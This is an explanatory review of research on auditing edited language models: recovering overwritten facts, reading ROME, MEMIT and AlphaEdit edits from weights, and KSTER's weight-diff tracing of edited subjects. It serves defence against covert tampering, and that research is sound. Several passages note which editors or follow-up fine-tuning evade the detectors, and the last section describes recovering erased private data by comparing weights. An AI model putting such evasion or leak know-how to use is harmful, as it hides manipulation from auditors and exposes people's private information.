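If an examiner suspects that a fact was edited, the model's middle layers can sometimes show its answer from before the edit. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, studied edits meant to delete an answer from a model. They applied the logit lens to the hidden states in the edited model's middle layers and listed 20 likely answers. Even when the edited model gave the deleted answer a probability of zero, that answer was on the list 38 per cent of the time.

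This could help someone recover an old answer, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone edited the fact. A list of 20 candidates contains at least 19 wrong answers, and an unedited model may also produce several plausible candidates before its final answer. Whoever edits the model can also remove most of the trace. When Patil and colleagues extended the edit's objective to the intermediate layers, the attack's success rate fell from 38 to 2.4 per cent without further damage to the model's other knowledge. That defence did worse against attacks it wasn't designed for, such as asking the question in different words.

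Detecting the old fact also depends on which hidden states are examined. Xie and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct after ROME and MEMIT edits, using prompts that mentioned the old object and led the model to give it as the answer again. In the early layers, at the subject's last token, the old object still ranked below the new one. It became stronger in later layers, where particular attention heads (separate parts of the attention step) added information about it at the end of the prompt. An examiner who looked only at the subject would have missed this. Because these prompts named the old object, the results don't show how easily it could be detected by someone who doesn't already know it.

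Holmov and colleagues offer stronger evidence that the old fact survives an edit. They used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that sets some of the edited matrix's weights to zero, then tested it on edits not used in training. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10 per cent of the weights made the old object more probable than the new one in 82 per cent of cases, and the model's top answer matched its answer from before the edit in 77 per cent. In Qwen2.5 7B, the mask made the old object more probable than the new one in only 68 per cent of cases.

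A mask that works for unrelated facts suggests that the edits have something in common. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention in later layers then added more to the score than usual. The later feed-forward networks behaved much as before. Holmov and colleagues argue that the edit outweighs the old fact instead of erasing it, and that this shared pattern may be what detectors learn to recognise. They didn't train a detector to test this, and they leave AlphaEdit and the meta-learning editors to future work.

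## Can an edit be read from the edited weights alone?

An examiner can often read part of a ROME edit from the weights alone. In tests on four models, a trained decoder identified the new object for more than nine in ten ROME edits. Removing the largest components of the edited matrix usually restored the model's original answer. But neither method recovers the subject of the edit, and both work much less well on AlphaEdit edits.

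An examiner may have to check a downloaded model that someone may have edited, without the original to compare it with or any idea which facts to ask about. This situation is common because people can upload fine-tuned models to platforms such as Hugging Face without saying how they trained them. *Position* argues that searching the weights for signs of any edit would be better than continuing to check individual answers. The classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?* can't do this, and the paper left detecting whether a model contains any edits to future work. Youssef and colleagues took up that problem in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*.

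### The pieces of a weight matrix

Their main tool is singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes only the part of the input that lies along its direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The input directions are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. The matrix that ROME edits has up to 1,600 pieces in GPT-2 XL and up to 4,096 in Llama 3 8B.

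ROME's update is itself a single piece of this kind, the residual r multiplied by a row vector. Its singular value is

‖r‖ · ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

which is never less than ‖r‖/‖k‖. If this number is well above the singular values of the original matrix, the largest piece of the edited matrix will be close to the update. If it is far below them, the largest pieces will usually stay almost as they were.

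The earlier two-dimensional example shows the first case. The original matrix was the identity, whose singular values are both 1, and the update has a singular value of √5, or about 2.24. The edited matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1), consists of a single piece, whose output direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the residual. Removing that piece removes the edit, but the matrix then returns (0, 0) for the edited key instead of the original (1, 0), because the piece also contained part of the old memory. In a matrix with thousands of pieces, losing one should do much less harm.

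Youssef and colleagues expected ROME's updates to stand out because ROME makes the new object's probability very high. To check, they measured the cosine similarity between the rows of the update and the rows of each of the 15 largest rank-one pieces of the edited matrix. One number per piece is enough because the update is also rank-one, and all the rows of a rank-one matrix lie along the same line. The table gives the averages for the five largest pieces.

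| Piece | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece is nearly the whole edit. In GPT-J, the edit is mostly in the first two pieces. In Llama 3, it is spread over several, and the pattern varies a lot between edits. Qwen2.5 7B resembles GPT-J, but with lower values.

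Because the pieces are at right angles, the squares of these similarities add up to the share of the update's squared length that removing the pieces removes. Taking the reported standard deviations into account, the first piece accounts for roughly 97 per cent in GPT-2 XL, and the first two for about 89 per cent in GPT-J. In Llama 3, the first four account for about 62 per cent and all 15 for about 78 per cent.

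### Removing the largest pieces

If the edit sits in the largest pieces, deleting them should remove it. Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits from CounterFact, ten for each of 31 relations. They replaced the edited matrix with a copy that lacked its k largest pieces, then gave the model the editing prompt again and checked the next token. Each cell below shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the same token as before the edit, followed by the percentage in which it still gave the new object.

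| Pieces removed | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 1.0 / 100 | 0.6 / 100 |
| 1 | 87.1 / 7.4 | 32.3 / 60.6 | 5.5 / 95.5 | 31.9 / 62.9 |
| 2 | 88.4 / 4.8 | 72.9 / 6.8 | 28.4 / 66.5 | 51.9 / 42.6 |
| 5 | 91.3 / 1.9 | 77.4 / 3.2 | 66.8 / 20.3 | 56.8 / 34.2 |
| 10 | 93.9 / 1.9 | 78.1 / 2.6 | 76.8 / 9.0 | 62.9 / 27.4 |
| 15 | 93.9 / 1.0 | 78.7 / 2.3 | 80.0 / 6.5 | 62.6 / 24.5 |

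The results closely follow the similarities. Removing one piece is enough in GPT-2 XL and removing two achieves most of the effect in GPT-J, but Llama 3 needs ten or more. The best scores at any k were 94.5 per cent for GPT-2 XL, 80.0 for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9 for Qwen. An examiner can't look for the best k because she doesn't know the original answers, but with ROME, removing 15 pieces did almost as well in every model.

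Removing an edit is easier than restoring what was there before. Llama 3 originally gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canada, and the edit changed this to Belgium. Removing the edit changed the answer to the United States, not back to Canada. About a quarter of the edits in Qwen, including one that named Nissan as the creator of the BMW 5 Series, survived the removal of 15 pieces.

The score also counts a return to the model's original wording, even when that wording does not contain the old object. For example, GPT-2 XL originally continued "Last Comic Standing was released on" with "DVD in the US", although the edit concerned the television channel. A score of 94 per cent therefore means that the model behaves as it did before the edit 94 per cent of the time, not that it gives the true answer that often.

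The rest of the next-token distribution recovered too. Youssef and colleagues measured how far it was from the original model's distribution using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Removing 15 pieces lowered the average from 6.04 to 0.009 in GPT-2 XL, from 11.57 to 0.22 in GPT-J, from 10.07 to 0.60 in Llama 3 and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen.

Removing pieces might also damage the model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links the largest pieces of Llama 3's feed-forward matrices to its general abilities, and attributes the collapse of models after many edits to gradual corruption of those pieces. But removing 15 pieces from ROME-edited Llama 3 models didn't lower their scores on six language tests. That experiment changed only one matrix, so the risk would be greater for an examiner who didn't know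 which layer to treat and stripped pieces from all of them.

A stripped copy of the model is a rough substitute for the missing original. An auditor can ask both versions the same questions and look at where their answers differ, without knowing any answer in advance. But she still has to ask about the edited fact, and some of the differences will come from damage done by the stripping rather than from an edit.

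### Does the matrix contain an edit at all?

The same operation offers a test that doesn't need a list of facts. Youssef and colleagues made 16 versions of the model by removing between 0 and 15 pieces from a matrix. They had each version continue the same 100 random Wikipedia passages by five tokens, then counted how many different continuations each passage produced.

An unedited GPT-J produced 1.37 different continuations per passage on average, and a ROME-edited one 2.46. In Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. Edited matrices were therefore more sensitive to the removal, even on text unrelated to the edited fact. The authors suggest this is because an edit is more prominent in the weights than an ordinary fact.

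An examiner can't choose a detection threshold from these averages. The paper doesn't report what share of edited matrices a threshold would catch or how often it would flag unedited ones. Without an unedited copy of the matrix, she also wouldn't know what is normal for it. She could compare it with the matrices in neighbouring layers, but removing the largest pieces may affect different layers differently.

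### Training a model to name the new object

EditScope, the other method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, is designed to identify the fact that an edit inserted. It keeps the prompt fixed and varies the edited matrix, whereas normally the weights are fixed and different prompts produce different answers.

The prompt consists of five new tokens with random embeddings. For each training example, the method inserts a matrix with one known edit into the model, runs the five tokens through the model and records the next-token probabilities. Gradient descent then adjusts the other weights in one layer to make the new object more probable. Training does not update the edited matrix, because it serves as the input. After enough examples, the adjusted model should predict the new object for a matrix that was not in the training data.

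Training used 600 edited matrices from 20 CounterFact relations, plus another 100 to decide when to stop. The test covered 300 further edits from the same relations and 330 from 11 relations not in the training set. The table shows how often the model produced the new object, as a percentage averaged over five runs. r-ROME is a corrected version of ROME.

| Model | ROME, known relations | ROME, new relations | r-ROME, known relations | r-ROME, new relations |
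|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

These scores come from training the rest of the edited layer. Training an earlier layer worked about as well, but accuracy fell when the trained layer came after the edited one, and fell further with distance. Weights before the edited matrix can learn to turn the five tokens into an input that brings out the edit, while later weights can only process the matrix's output. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mainly to editing overfit, the same fault that makes the new object turn up in answers to other questions.

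EditScope can read an edit from a suspect matrix without the original matrix, but training it requires the original, because each of the 600 training matrices is the original plus one edit. A developer could train EditScope once for a published model and share the result. An examiner without the original could try adding her own sample edits to the suspect matrix, but each training matrix would then contain two edits, and the paper doesn't test this approach.

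The new relations also resemble those used in training, because many CounterFact relations have the same kinds of object. A person's birthplace, an organisation's headquarters and a band's city of origin are all cities, so a model trained on some of these relations has already learned to output city names. The test doesn't separate objects that appeared in training from objects that didn't. Accuracy was slightly lower on a second dataset that the authors built from the knowledge base YAGO, and they attribute the drop to its longer names.

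Every matrix in these tests contained an edit. Given an unedited matrix, EditScope would still produce a most likely token, and an examiner might mistake that token for the object of an edit. EditScope would probably also identify the object of an edit made to correct an error.

### Finding the layer and the relation

To use EditScope, one has to know which matrix to examine. Each row of a ROME update is a multiple of the same vector. In the two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80 per cent of these rows point the same way, so adding the update shifts most rows of the edited matrix in one direction and makes them more alike.

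Youssef and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between all pairs of rows in a weight matrix. For the unedited matrix in GPT-2 XL, it was 0.00009. After edits, the averages for the 31 relations ranged from 0.0055 to 0.018, about 60 to 200 times as high. In GPT-J, they were about 8 to 27 times the original value. The edited matrices stood out clearly from the unedited matrices in the other layers, so an examiner could find the edited layer with a short calculation.

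This doesn't work in Llama 3, because about half the rows of the update point in the opposite direction to the rest. They cancel out, so the average similarity stays close to zero. An examiner could instead start with the layers that popular editing software edits by default, or run the other tests on each layer in turn.

The relation is harder to identify than the object. A linear classifier was trained to identify the relation from 50 edits per relation, with each edited matrix compressed to 50 numbers. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

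| Possible relations | Guessing | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 56.7 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 64.9 | 57.2 | 26.6 |

Some of this accuracy may come from the object of the edited fact, since a classifier that recognises "Tamil" or "Finnish" in the weights can guess that the edit concerned a language. An examiner who suspects a few particular kinds of manipulation, such as changes to who owns or makes a product, could limit the classifier's choices to those and get more reliable answers.

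Even if both readings are correct, they don't identify the subject of the edit. Someone who knows that a model contains an edit of the form "is in the city of Rome" doesn't yet know that it concerns the Eiffel Tower. She would have to ask the model about many buildings and look for false answers that name Rome. That is still a far smaller search than testing every fact the model might know.

### Editors that hide the edit better

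MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each change five or six matrices instead of one. Youssef and colleagues ran smaller experiments on these methods, using single edits. For EditScope, they trained only the layer before the first edited one. To remove an edit, they took the same number of pieces out of every edited matrix. The table gives EditScope's accuracy on known relations and the best score for restoring the original answer, both in per cent.

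| Editor and model | New object named | Original answer restored | Pieces removed from each matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 74.4 | 1 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7 | 71.0 | 1 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 54.9 | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 74.8 | 54 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 81 | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 64 | 2,162 |

MEND's edits are the easiest to read from the weights. The edit is almost entirely in the largest piece, and removing that piece eliminated nearly all of the false answers. Removing a second piece, however, reduced the share of original answers in GPT-J from 71.0 to 11.0 per cent. It therefore helps to know which method made the edit, because an examiner who routinely removed 15 pieces would do worse on a MEND edit than one who removed a single piece.

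EditScope fails almost completely on edits made with AlphaEdit. EditScope's developers think AlphaEdit avoids overfitting, which would leave the new object less prominent in the weights. But Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL was as confident in AlphaEdit's edits as in those of EMMET, a ROME-type editor, which fits poorly with that explanation. A model can evidently be almost certain of an edited answer without the edit being prominent in the weights.

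The null-space projection is a likelier cause, and it is also the paper's explanation for why removal takes so many pieces. The largest pieces of a matrix probably respond to common inputs, which the projection keeps the update away from, so the edit ends up among the smaller pieces. Restoring the original answers required removing 475 of at most 1,600 pieces from each of five matrices in GPT-2 XL, and more than half of the pieces from each of five matrices in Llama 3. The paper checks general abilities after removal only for ROME with 15 pieces removed, so it is unclear how well these models still worked.

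Scores were similar or somewhat lower when many facts were edited. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, the best score was 81 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 63 per cent in Llama 3, about the same as for single edits. MEMIT's scores fell from 54.9 to 47 per cent in Qwen and from 74.8 to 67 per cent in Mistral. Inserting the 1,000 facts in ten successive batches gave similar results. All of these scores use the best k, which ranged from 105 to 1,065 across the single-batch tests, and an examiner would have no obvious way to choose it.

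### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Removing whole pieces of the edited weights erases every edit at once, including legitimate corrections. Jiang and colleagues' selective method can't find edits itself, but its results are relevant to how separate edits are stored.

The method modifies the largest pieces, 256 in GPT-2 XL and 512 in the larger models. It multiplies each entry of the vectors u and v in those pieces by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, which keeps the entry if it is near 1 and erases it if it is near 0. The method then rescales each vector to its original length, so that only its direction changes.

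Gradient descent sets the gates by minimising

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. L₁ measures how far the model's answers about the chosen facts are from those of a copy without any of the large pieces, which stands in for the unavailable original. L₂ penalises any change in the layer's output at tokens other than the subject's last, where locate-and-edit methods write. The edits that the model should keep play no part in the training.

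In the main experiment, they inserted 100 facts into a model and then tried to undo 50 of them. The table shows the percentage of next tokens that match on CounterFact. The second and third columns compare predictions for those 50 facts with the original model's, before and after the attempt to undo them. The last column compares predictions for the other 50 with the edited model's.

| Editor and model | Chosen facts match original, before | Chosen facts match original, after | Other edits kept |
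|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 21 | 96 | 74 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 28 | 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 47 | 82 | 84 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 21 | 59 | 55 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 33 | 84 | 84 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 26 | 50 | 57 |

The figures in the first column are above zero because the prompts are rewordings, and some edits never changed the answer to those. Training the gates on the same rewordings also inflated the results. On the editor's exact prompts, the ROME-edited models gave the original token for 59 per cent of the chosen facts in GPT-2 XL and 46 per cent in Llama 3, up from zero in both. So about half of these edits still had some effect on the original wording.

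Jiang and colleagues conclude that each edit occupies only a few entries of the large pieces, and that a moderate number of edits don't overlap much. Their results show that one can undo many edits without losing the others, even though nothing in the training directly protected the others. This became harder with 1,000 edits in the model. After 50 of them were undone in Llama 3, only 44 per cent of the remaining edits survived for AlphaEdit, and only 28 per cent for MEMIT.

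But edits can be separable without occupying separate entries. Each edit responds to its own subject's key, and keys for different subjects overlap little, so any sufficiently flexible method might learn to change the output for some keys but not others. The gates are flexible, since there are about two million of them in GPT-2 XL. Much of the selectivity also came from the L₂ term. Without it, the share of other edits kept in ROME-edited GPT-2 XL fell from 74 to 23 per cent.

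Results from a simpler method support the same interpretation. This method uses AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the stripped copy's answers, without regard to individual entries. On ROME-edited Llama 3, it matched the original on 76 per cent of the chosen facts, the same as the gates, and kept 91 per cent of the other edits, compared with 84 per cent for the gates. On zsRE, the gates usually kept more of the other edits.

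### Edited or just fine-tuned?

All of the experiments in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* used published models that had been changed only by edits. Models shared online have often been fine-tuned further, for instance to follow instructions or to write in a particular style. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and no one seems to have measured how it affects these tests.

Fine-tuning with LoRA could be mistaken for an edit, because what it adds to a matrix is the sum of a small number of rank-one pieces. If the addition is strong enough, it could show up among the matrix's largest pieces, as a ROME edit does, and make the model's continuations more sensitive to the removal of those pieces. The number of unusual layers might help to tell the two apart, since an edit usually changes one to six matrices in the middle of the network, while fine-tuning tends to change many.

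Fine-tuning could also hide an edit, because EditScope relies on the rest of the network being the one it was trained with, and further training would change that network. An editor could train the model a little after inserting the falsehood, or use AlphaEdit, which already defeats EditScope.

An examiner who knows which base model the suspect model came from could run the tests on several fine-tuned versions of that base model with no inserted facts, to see what ordinary fine-tuning looks like. If the developer has published the base model's weights, she can also subtract them from the suspect model's weights.

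## What does comparing the weights before and after an edit recover?

Comparing the weights before and after an edit recovers most of what the editor changed if the editor used a known locate-and-edit method and the examiner has a list of possible subjects and prompts. The difference between the two sets of weights shows how many facts changed. In tests with 10 to 100 edits, it also identified 93 to 100 per cent of the edited subjects. The examiner can then look for the prompt that the edit affected most and run it through both models to get the old object and the new one.

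Sun and colleagues developed this method, which they call KSTER. The methods in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* work without the original weights and recover the new object but not the subject. The subject is the easiest part to recover when the original weights are available.

### The key in the rows of the update

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the update matrix ΔW had the rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), which are both multiples of the edited key k = (1, 0). The same holds for any ROME update when C is the identity, because the residual only sets the length and sign of each row. An examiner who subtracts the old weights from the new ones can therefore find the direction of the key without knowing the new object.

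In that example, the matrix C, which describes the directions the layer's keys usually occupy, was the identity. With the second version of C, whose rows are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), the rows of ΔW become (−1, 0.6) and (2, −1.2). They still lie along one line, but not along the key. Multiplying ΔW by C corrects this, because the rows of ΔWC are (−0.64, 0) and (1.28, 0), which are again multiples of (1, 0).

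The examiner can now compare this direction with the keys of possible subjects. A subject with the key (0.96, 0.28) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the edited key and is a strong candidate. One with the key (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of only 0.6.

### Many edits in one matrix

MEMIT writes a whole batch of facts into the same matrix, so their keys are mixed together. Its update is ΔW = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of K are the edited keys and those of R are the residuals. To see what the rows contain, start with a product that one can expand and regroup:

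(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)Kᵀ = Kᵀ + KᵀC⁻¹K Kᵀ = KᵀC⁻¹(C + K Kᵀ).

Multiplying on the left by the inverse of the first bracket and on the right by the inverse of the last gives

Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹.

The left side is the part of MEMIT's formula that follows R. Replacing it with the right side and multiplying the whole update by C leaves

ΔWC = A Kᵀ, with A = R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹.

Sun and colleagues reach the same result through the standard Woodbury identity. The rows of Kᵀ are the edited keys, so every row of ΔWC is a weighted sum of those keys, with the weights given by A. The row space of ΔWC therefore lies within the span of the edited keys. The residuals appear only in A, so the examiner still doesn't need to know them.

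The same formula gives the number of edits. If none of the N keys is a linear combination of the others, and the same holds for the N residuals, ΔW has rank N, which means it has exactly N singular values above zero. This is a safe assumption for a hundred edits in a layer with thousands of dimensions. It fails for very large batches, because the edited matrix in Llama 3 8B can't have a rank above 4,096 however many facts the editor inserts.

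The method needs a small change for AlphaEdit's update. AlphaEdit's projection P removes the part of each key that lies outside the free directions, and no analysis of ΔW can recover that part. The rows of ΔW are weighted sums of the projected keys Pk, so the examiner applies P to the candidates' keys before comparing them. She doesn't multiply by C in this case.

### A key without the editor's prompt

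The examiner doesn't know the sentence the editor used, so she has to compute each candidate's key with a sentence of her own. This works only if the key depends on the subject and hardly at all on the words around it.

Words after the subject can't affect the key, but words before it could. Sun and colleagues found that a subject's key stays very similar across sentences. They tested ten well-known people, including Marie Curie and Alan Turing, in ten templates with long openings, such as "Considering their family background and early upbringing, the mother tongue of". In every template, more than half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attention went to the subject's own tokens.

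KSTER uses only the first of the layers that the editor changed. Everything below that layer is the same in both models, so the original model can supply the candidates' keys. An early layer also helps because a subject's keys vary more with wording in deeper layers, as He and colleagues found.

### Finding the subjects

The first stage of KSTER has four steps:

1. Count the edits, N, from the rank of ΔW.
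2. Compute ΔWC and its singular value decomposition, and keep the N input directions with the largest singular values. These span the same space as the edited keys.
3. Run each candidate subject through the original model in the sentence "The mother tongue of … is" and record its key k at the subject's last token.
4. Score the candidate by the share of the key's length that lies in that space, ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖, where the columns of V are the N directions. The N candidates with the highest scores are the suspects.

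With one edit, ρ is the absolute value of the cosine similarity. With several, an unedited subject could score highly if its key were a combination of edited keys. For example, if the edited keys were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an unedited subject with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0) would get a perfect score. This is unlikely in a real layer. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 components, so a random direction would score only about 0.08 against 100 edited keys, although real keys overlap more than random ones.

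Sun and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 2,000 candidate subjects from the dataset that supplied the edits. They compared it with a method that uses only a model's output scores before and after the edit. This second method gives both versions of the model the same sentence for each candidate, then picks the candidates whose next-token probabilities changed most. The table gives the percentage of edited subjects found on CounterFact, averaged over five runs.

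| Model and number of edits | MEMIT, weights | MEMIT, outputs | AlphaEdit, weights | AlphaEdit, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 10 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| GPT-J, 100 | 95 | 88 | 96 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B, 10 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 | 99 | 68 | 99 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 10 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 100 | 94 | 59 | 95 | 51 |

The weights gave equally good results on zsRE. AlphaEdit offers no protection here, although the attempt to name the new object from its edited weights alone failed. Its update may be hard to find in the edited matrix, but subtracting the original matrix isolates it.

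The outputs were nearly as informative as the weights for ten edits in GPT-J, but much less so for large batches in the newer models. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the effects of different edits. The comparison probably understates what outputs can reveal, because it uses a question about mother tongue for every candidate, whatever the edit concerned. For facts learned through fine-tuning, *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) reports recovering exact names and numbers from the model's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

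For ROME, the subject could be identified from the weights every time. It could also be identified from the outputs every time, except in Qwen on zsRE, where the success rate was 80 per cent. Each of these figures is based on only five edits, one in each of five runs.

KSTER also works well when the list of candidates is long. Sun and colleagues extended the list to ten million names and looked for 100 MEMIT edits. In Llama, the share of edited CounterFact subjects found fell only from 99 to 96 per cent. KSTER returns exactly as many subjects as there are edits, so 96 per cent of the subjects it returned were also correct. By comparison, if ten of 10,000 facts were edited, only about 7 per cent of the facts flagged by the best hidden-state classifier would have been edited. But the added candidates were people's names from the film database IMDb, which may be easy to distinguish from an edited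 company or city.

Recall was still 94 to 100 per cent after up to ten rounds of 100 edits each, though this is less impressive for the longest runs. If the list still had 2,000 subjects, half of them had been edited after ten rounds, and guessing would have found half of those.

Sun and colleagues also prove that the method finds exactly the right subjects if every edited subject's key lies closer to the recovered space than every unedited subject's key. Because that assumption already contains most of the conclusion, the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

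### Finding the prompt

Knowing that someone edited a fact about the Eiffel Tower doesn't tell the examiner whether it concerned the tower's city, height or architect. KSTER's second stage puts about 1,000 candidate prompts about the subject to both models and scores each by the relative fall in next-token entropy:

score = (H before − H after) / (H after + 10⁻⁹).

The tiny number only prevents division by zero. Dividing by the entropy after the edit favours prompts on which the edited model is nearly certain.

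*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) gives the token probabilities for one ROME edit from Microsoft to Apple. Before the edit, the top three tokens were "Microsoft" (25.8 per cent), "Nokia" (20.1) and "the" (10.7). Afterwards, "Apple" had 99.2 per cent. These figures imply that the entropy fell from at least about 1.9 nats to less than 0.1, for a score of about 20 or more. A similar fall on another prompt, from 3.4 to 1.6, would give a score of only 1.1.

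The next table shows how often (in per cent) the correct prompt ranked among the top 1, 5 or 20 candidates after 100 MEMIT edits.

| Model | CounterFact, top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 | zsRE, top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50 | 92 | 99 | 32 | 61 | 83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 81 | 94 | 33 | 57 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 86 | 97 | 8 | 29 | 55 |

Across all batch sizes, the top 20 contained the correct prompt for 94 to 99 per cent of MEMIT edits on CounterFact and 55 to 90 per cent on zsRE. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower zsRE results to the more complex wording of its questions. For AlphaEdit, the ranges were 87 to 100 per cent on CounterFact and 42 to 88 per cent on zsRE. Using a longer list of 10,000 prompts lowered the CounterFact results by at most two percentage points. They claim the same for zsRE, but their figures for Qwen fall from 63 to 52 per cent.

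The original model does little at this stage to get the correct prompt into the top 20. Ranking prompts by the edited model's entropy alone, lowest first, put it there for 92 per cent of CounterFact edits in Llama, compared with 94 per cent for the full score. The original model helped more with the single best guess, which was right 51 per cent of the time with it and 35 per cent without it.

Finding the prompt depends on the edited model's unusual confidence, so an editor who stops the search for the value vector early would probably make this stage less accurate. Finding the subject depends instead on the key, which is the same however confident the edit is.

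### Recovering the answers

With a subject and a prompt, the examiner can get the old object from the original model and the new one from the edited model. Sun and colleagues measured only how often the whole procedure recovers the old output. The percentages below are for 100 MEMIT edits, grouped by how many candidate prompts the examiner tries for each subject.

| Dataset and model | 1 prompt | 5 prompts | 20 prompts |
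|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 35 | 64 | 78 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 32 | 61 | 74 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 64 | 81 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 28 | 47 | 62 |
| zsRE, Llama 3 8B | 7 | 21 | 42 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 53 | 65 |

The CounterFact figures for 20 prompts are well below those for finding the prompt, so even the correct prompt often failed to produce the expected old output. For Qwen on zsRE, however, the first prompt was correct for only 8 per cent of edits but produced the old output for 25 per cent, presumably because different questions can have the same answer.

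Twenty prompts also produce up to twenty answers. The examiner can ignore any prompt to which both models give the same answer, but she still has to decide which of the remaining answers the editor meant to change.

### Edits that raise entropy

When the correct prompt missed the top five, it tended to rank either between 6 and 100 or almost at the bottom, between 700 and 1,000. The two groups have different causes.

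In the first group, the edits spread to similar questions. When the edit changed where the metal band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the correct prompt ranked only 17th, behind other prompts about places, such as the location of the band's headquarters. The edited model had become more certain about all of them, as if the band were a company or a piece of software. This resembles editing overfit. Even one of these wrong prompts could lead the examiner to the new object.

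The second group, which Sun and colleagues call confused edits, made the model less certain. The new fact requires a change that conflicts with the statistics in C, so the altered weights make the new object more probable but leave other answers with much of their probability.

Suppose the original model gives the old object a probability of 90 per cent and one alternative 10 per cent, an entropy of 0.33 nats. After the edit, the new object has 50 per cent, the old one 30 and a third answer 20, an entropy of 1.03 nats. The new object is now the top answer, so the edit has succeeded, but the prompt's score is −0.68. Prompts that the edit hardly affected have scores near zero and rank above it.

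Because the score depends on the change in entropy, it can also miss an edit that replaces one confident answer with another. If the original model was 98 per cent sure of Paris and the edited one is 98 per cent sure of Rome, the entropy may not change. CounterFact contains many obscure facts about which the original model is uncertain, so the results may be too optimistic for famous facts. Measuring how far the two models' probabilities differ for each prompt, as the output-only method does for subjects, should catch both this case and the confused edits.

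### What the examiner must already know

KSTER can only rank the candidates it receives, so if the edited subject isn't on the list, it will name someone else. A low score for a subject it names might show that the edited one is missing, but Sun and colleagues give no threshold. It is easy to compile a list of ten million people's names, but the list of prompts has to cover every kind of fact that someone might have changed.

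The examiner also has to know which editing method was used, or try each in turn, because MEMIT and AlphaEdit call for different calculations. She doesn't need the editor's own copy of C, since she can estimate it from the original model. For MEMIT, 100 text samples were enough, even from a different collection of texts. The weight that MEMIT applies to C doesn't matter, because it scales the rows of ΔWC without changing their direction.

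In practice, rounding makes the edits harder to count. Developers usually publish weights in bf16, a format that rounds every number to about two or three significant digits. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, warns that this rounding adds many tiny singular values to the difference between two models. A matrix with ten edits could then appear to have thousands. The examiner would have to count only the singular values too large to come from rounding, and could miss a weak edit.

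### An audit and a leak

Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the method to check what a developer has changed, and they propose making such checks a standard requirement. Suppose a company publishes a new version of an open model and says it has corrected ten outdated facts. If the difference in weights has a rank of eleven, the company made one edit it didn't mention. The regulator can search for the subject of that edit and confirm that the other ten are the ones the company described.

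The same procedure can expose information that an edit was meant to erase. A developer might learn that a published model can output Alice's phone number and edit the model to prevent this. Anyone who kept the old version can compare its weights with the new ones, find Alice's name and the relevant prompt, and then prompt the old model for a number they would not otherwise have known to look for.

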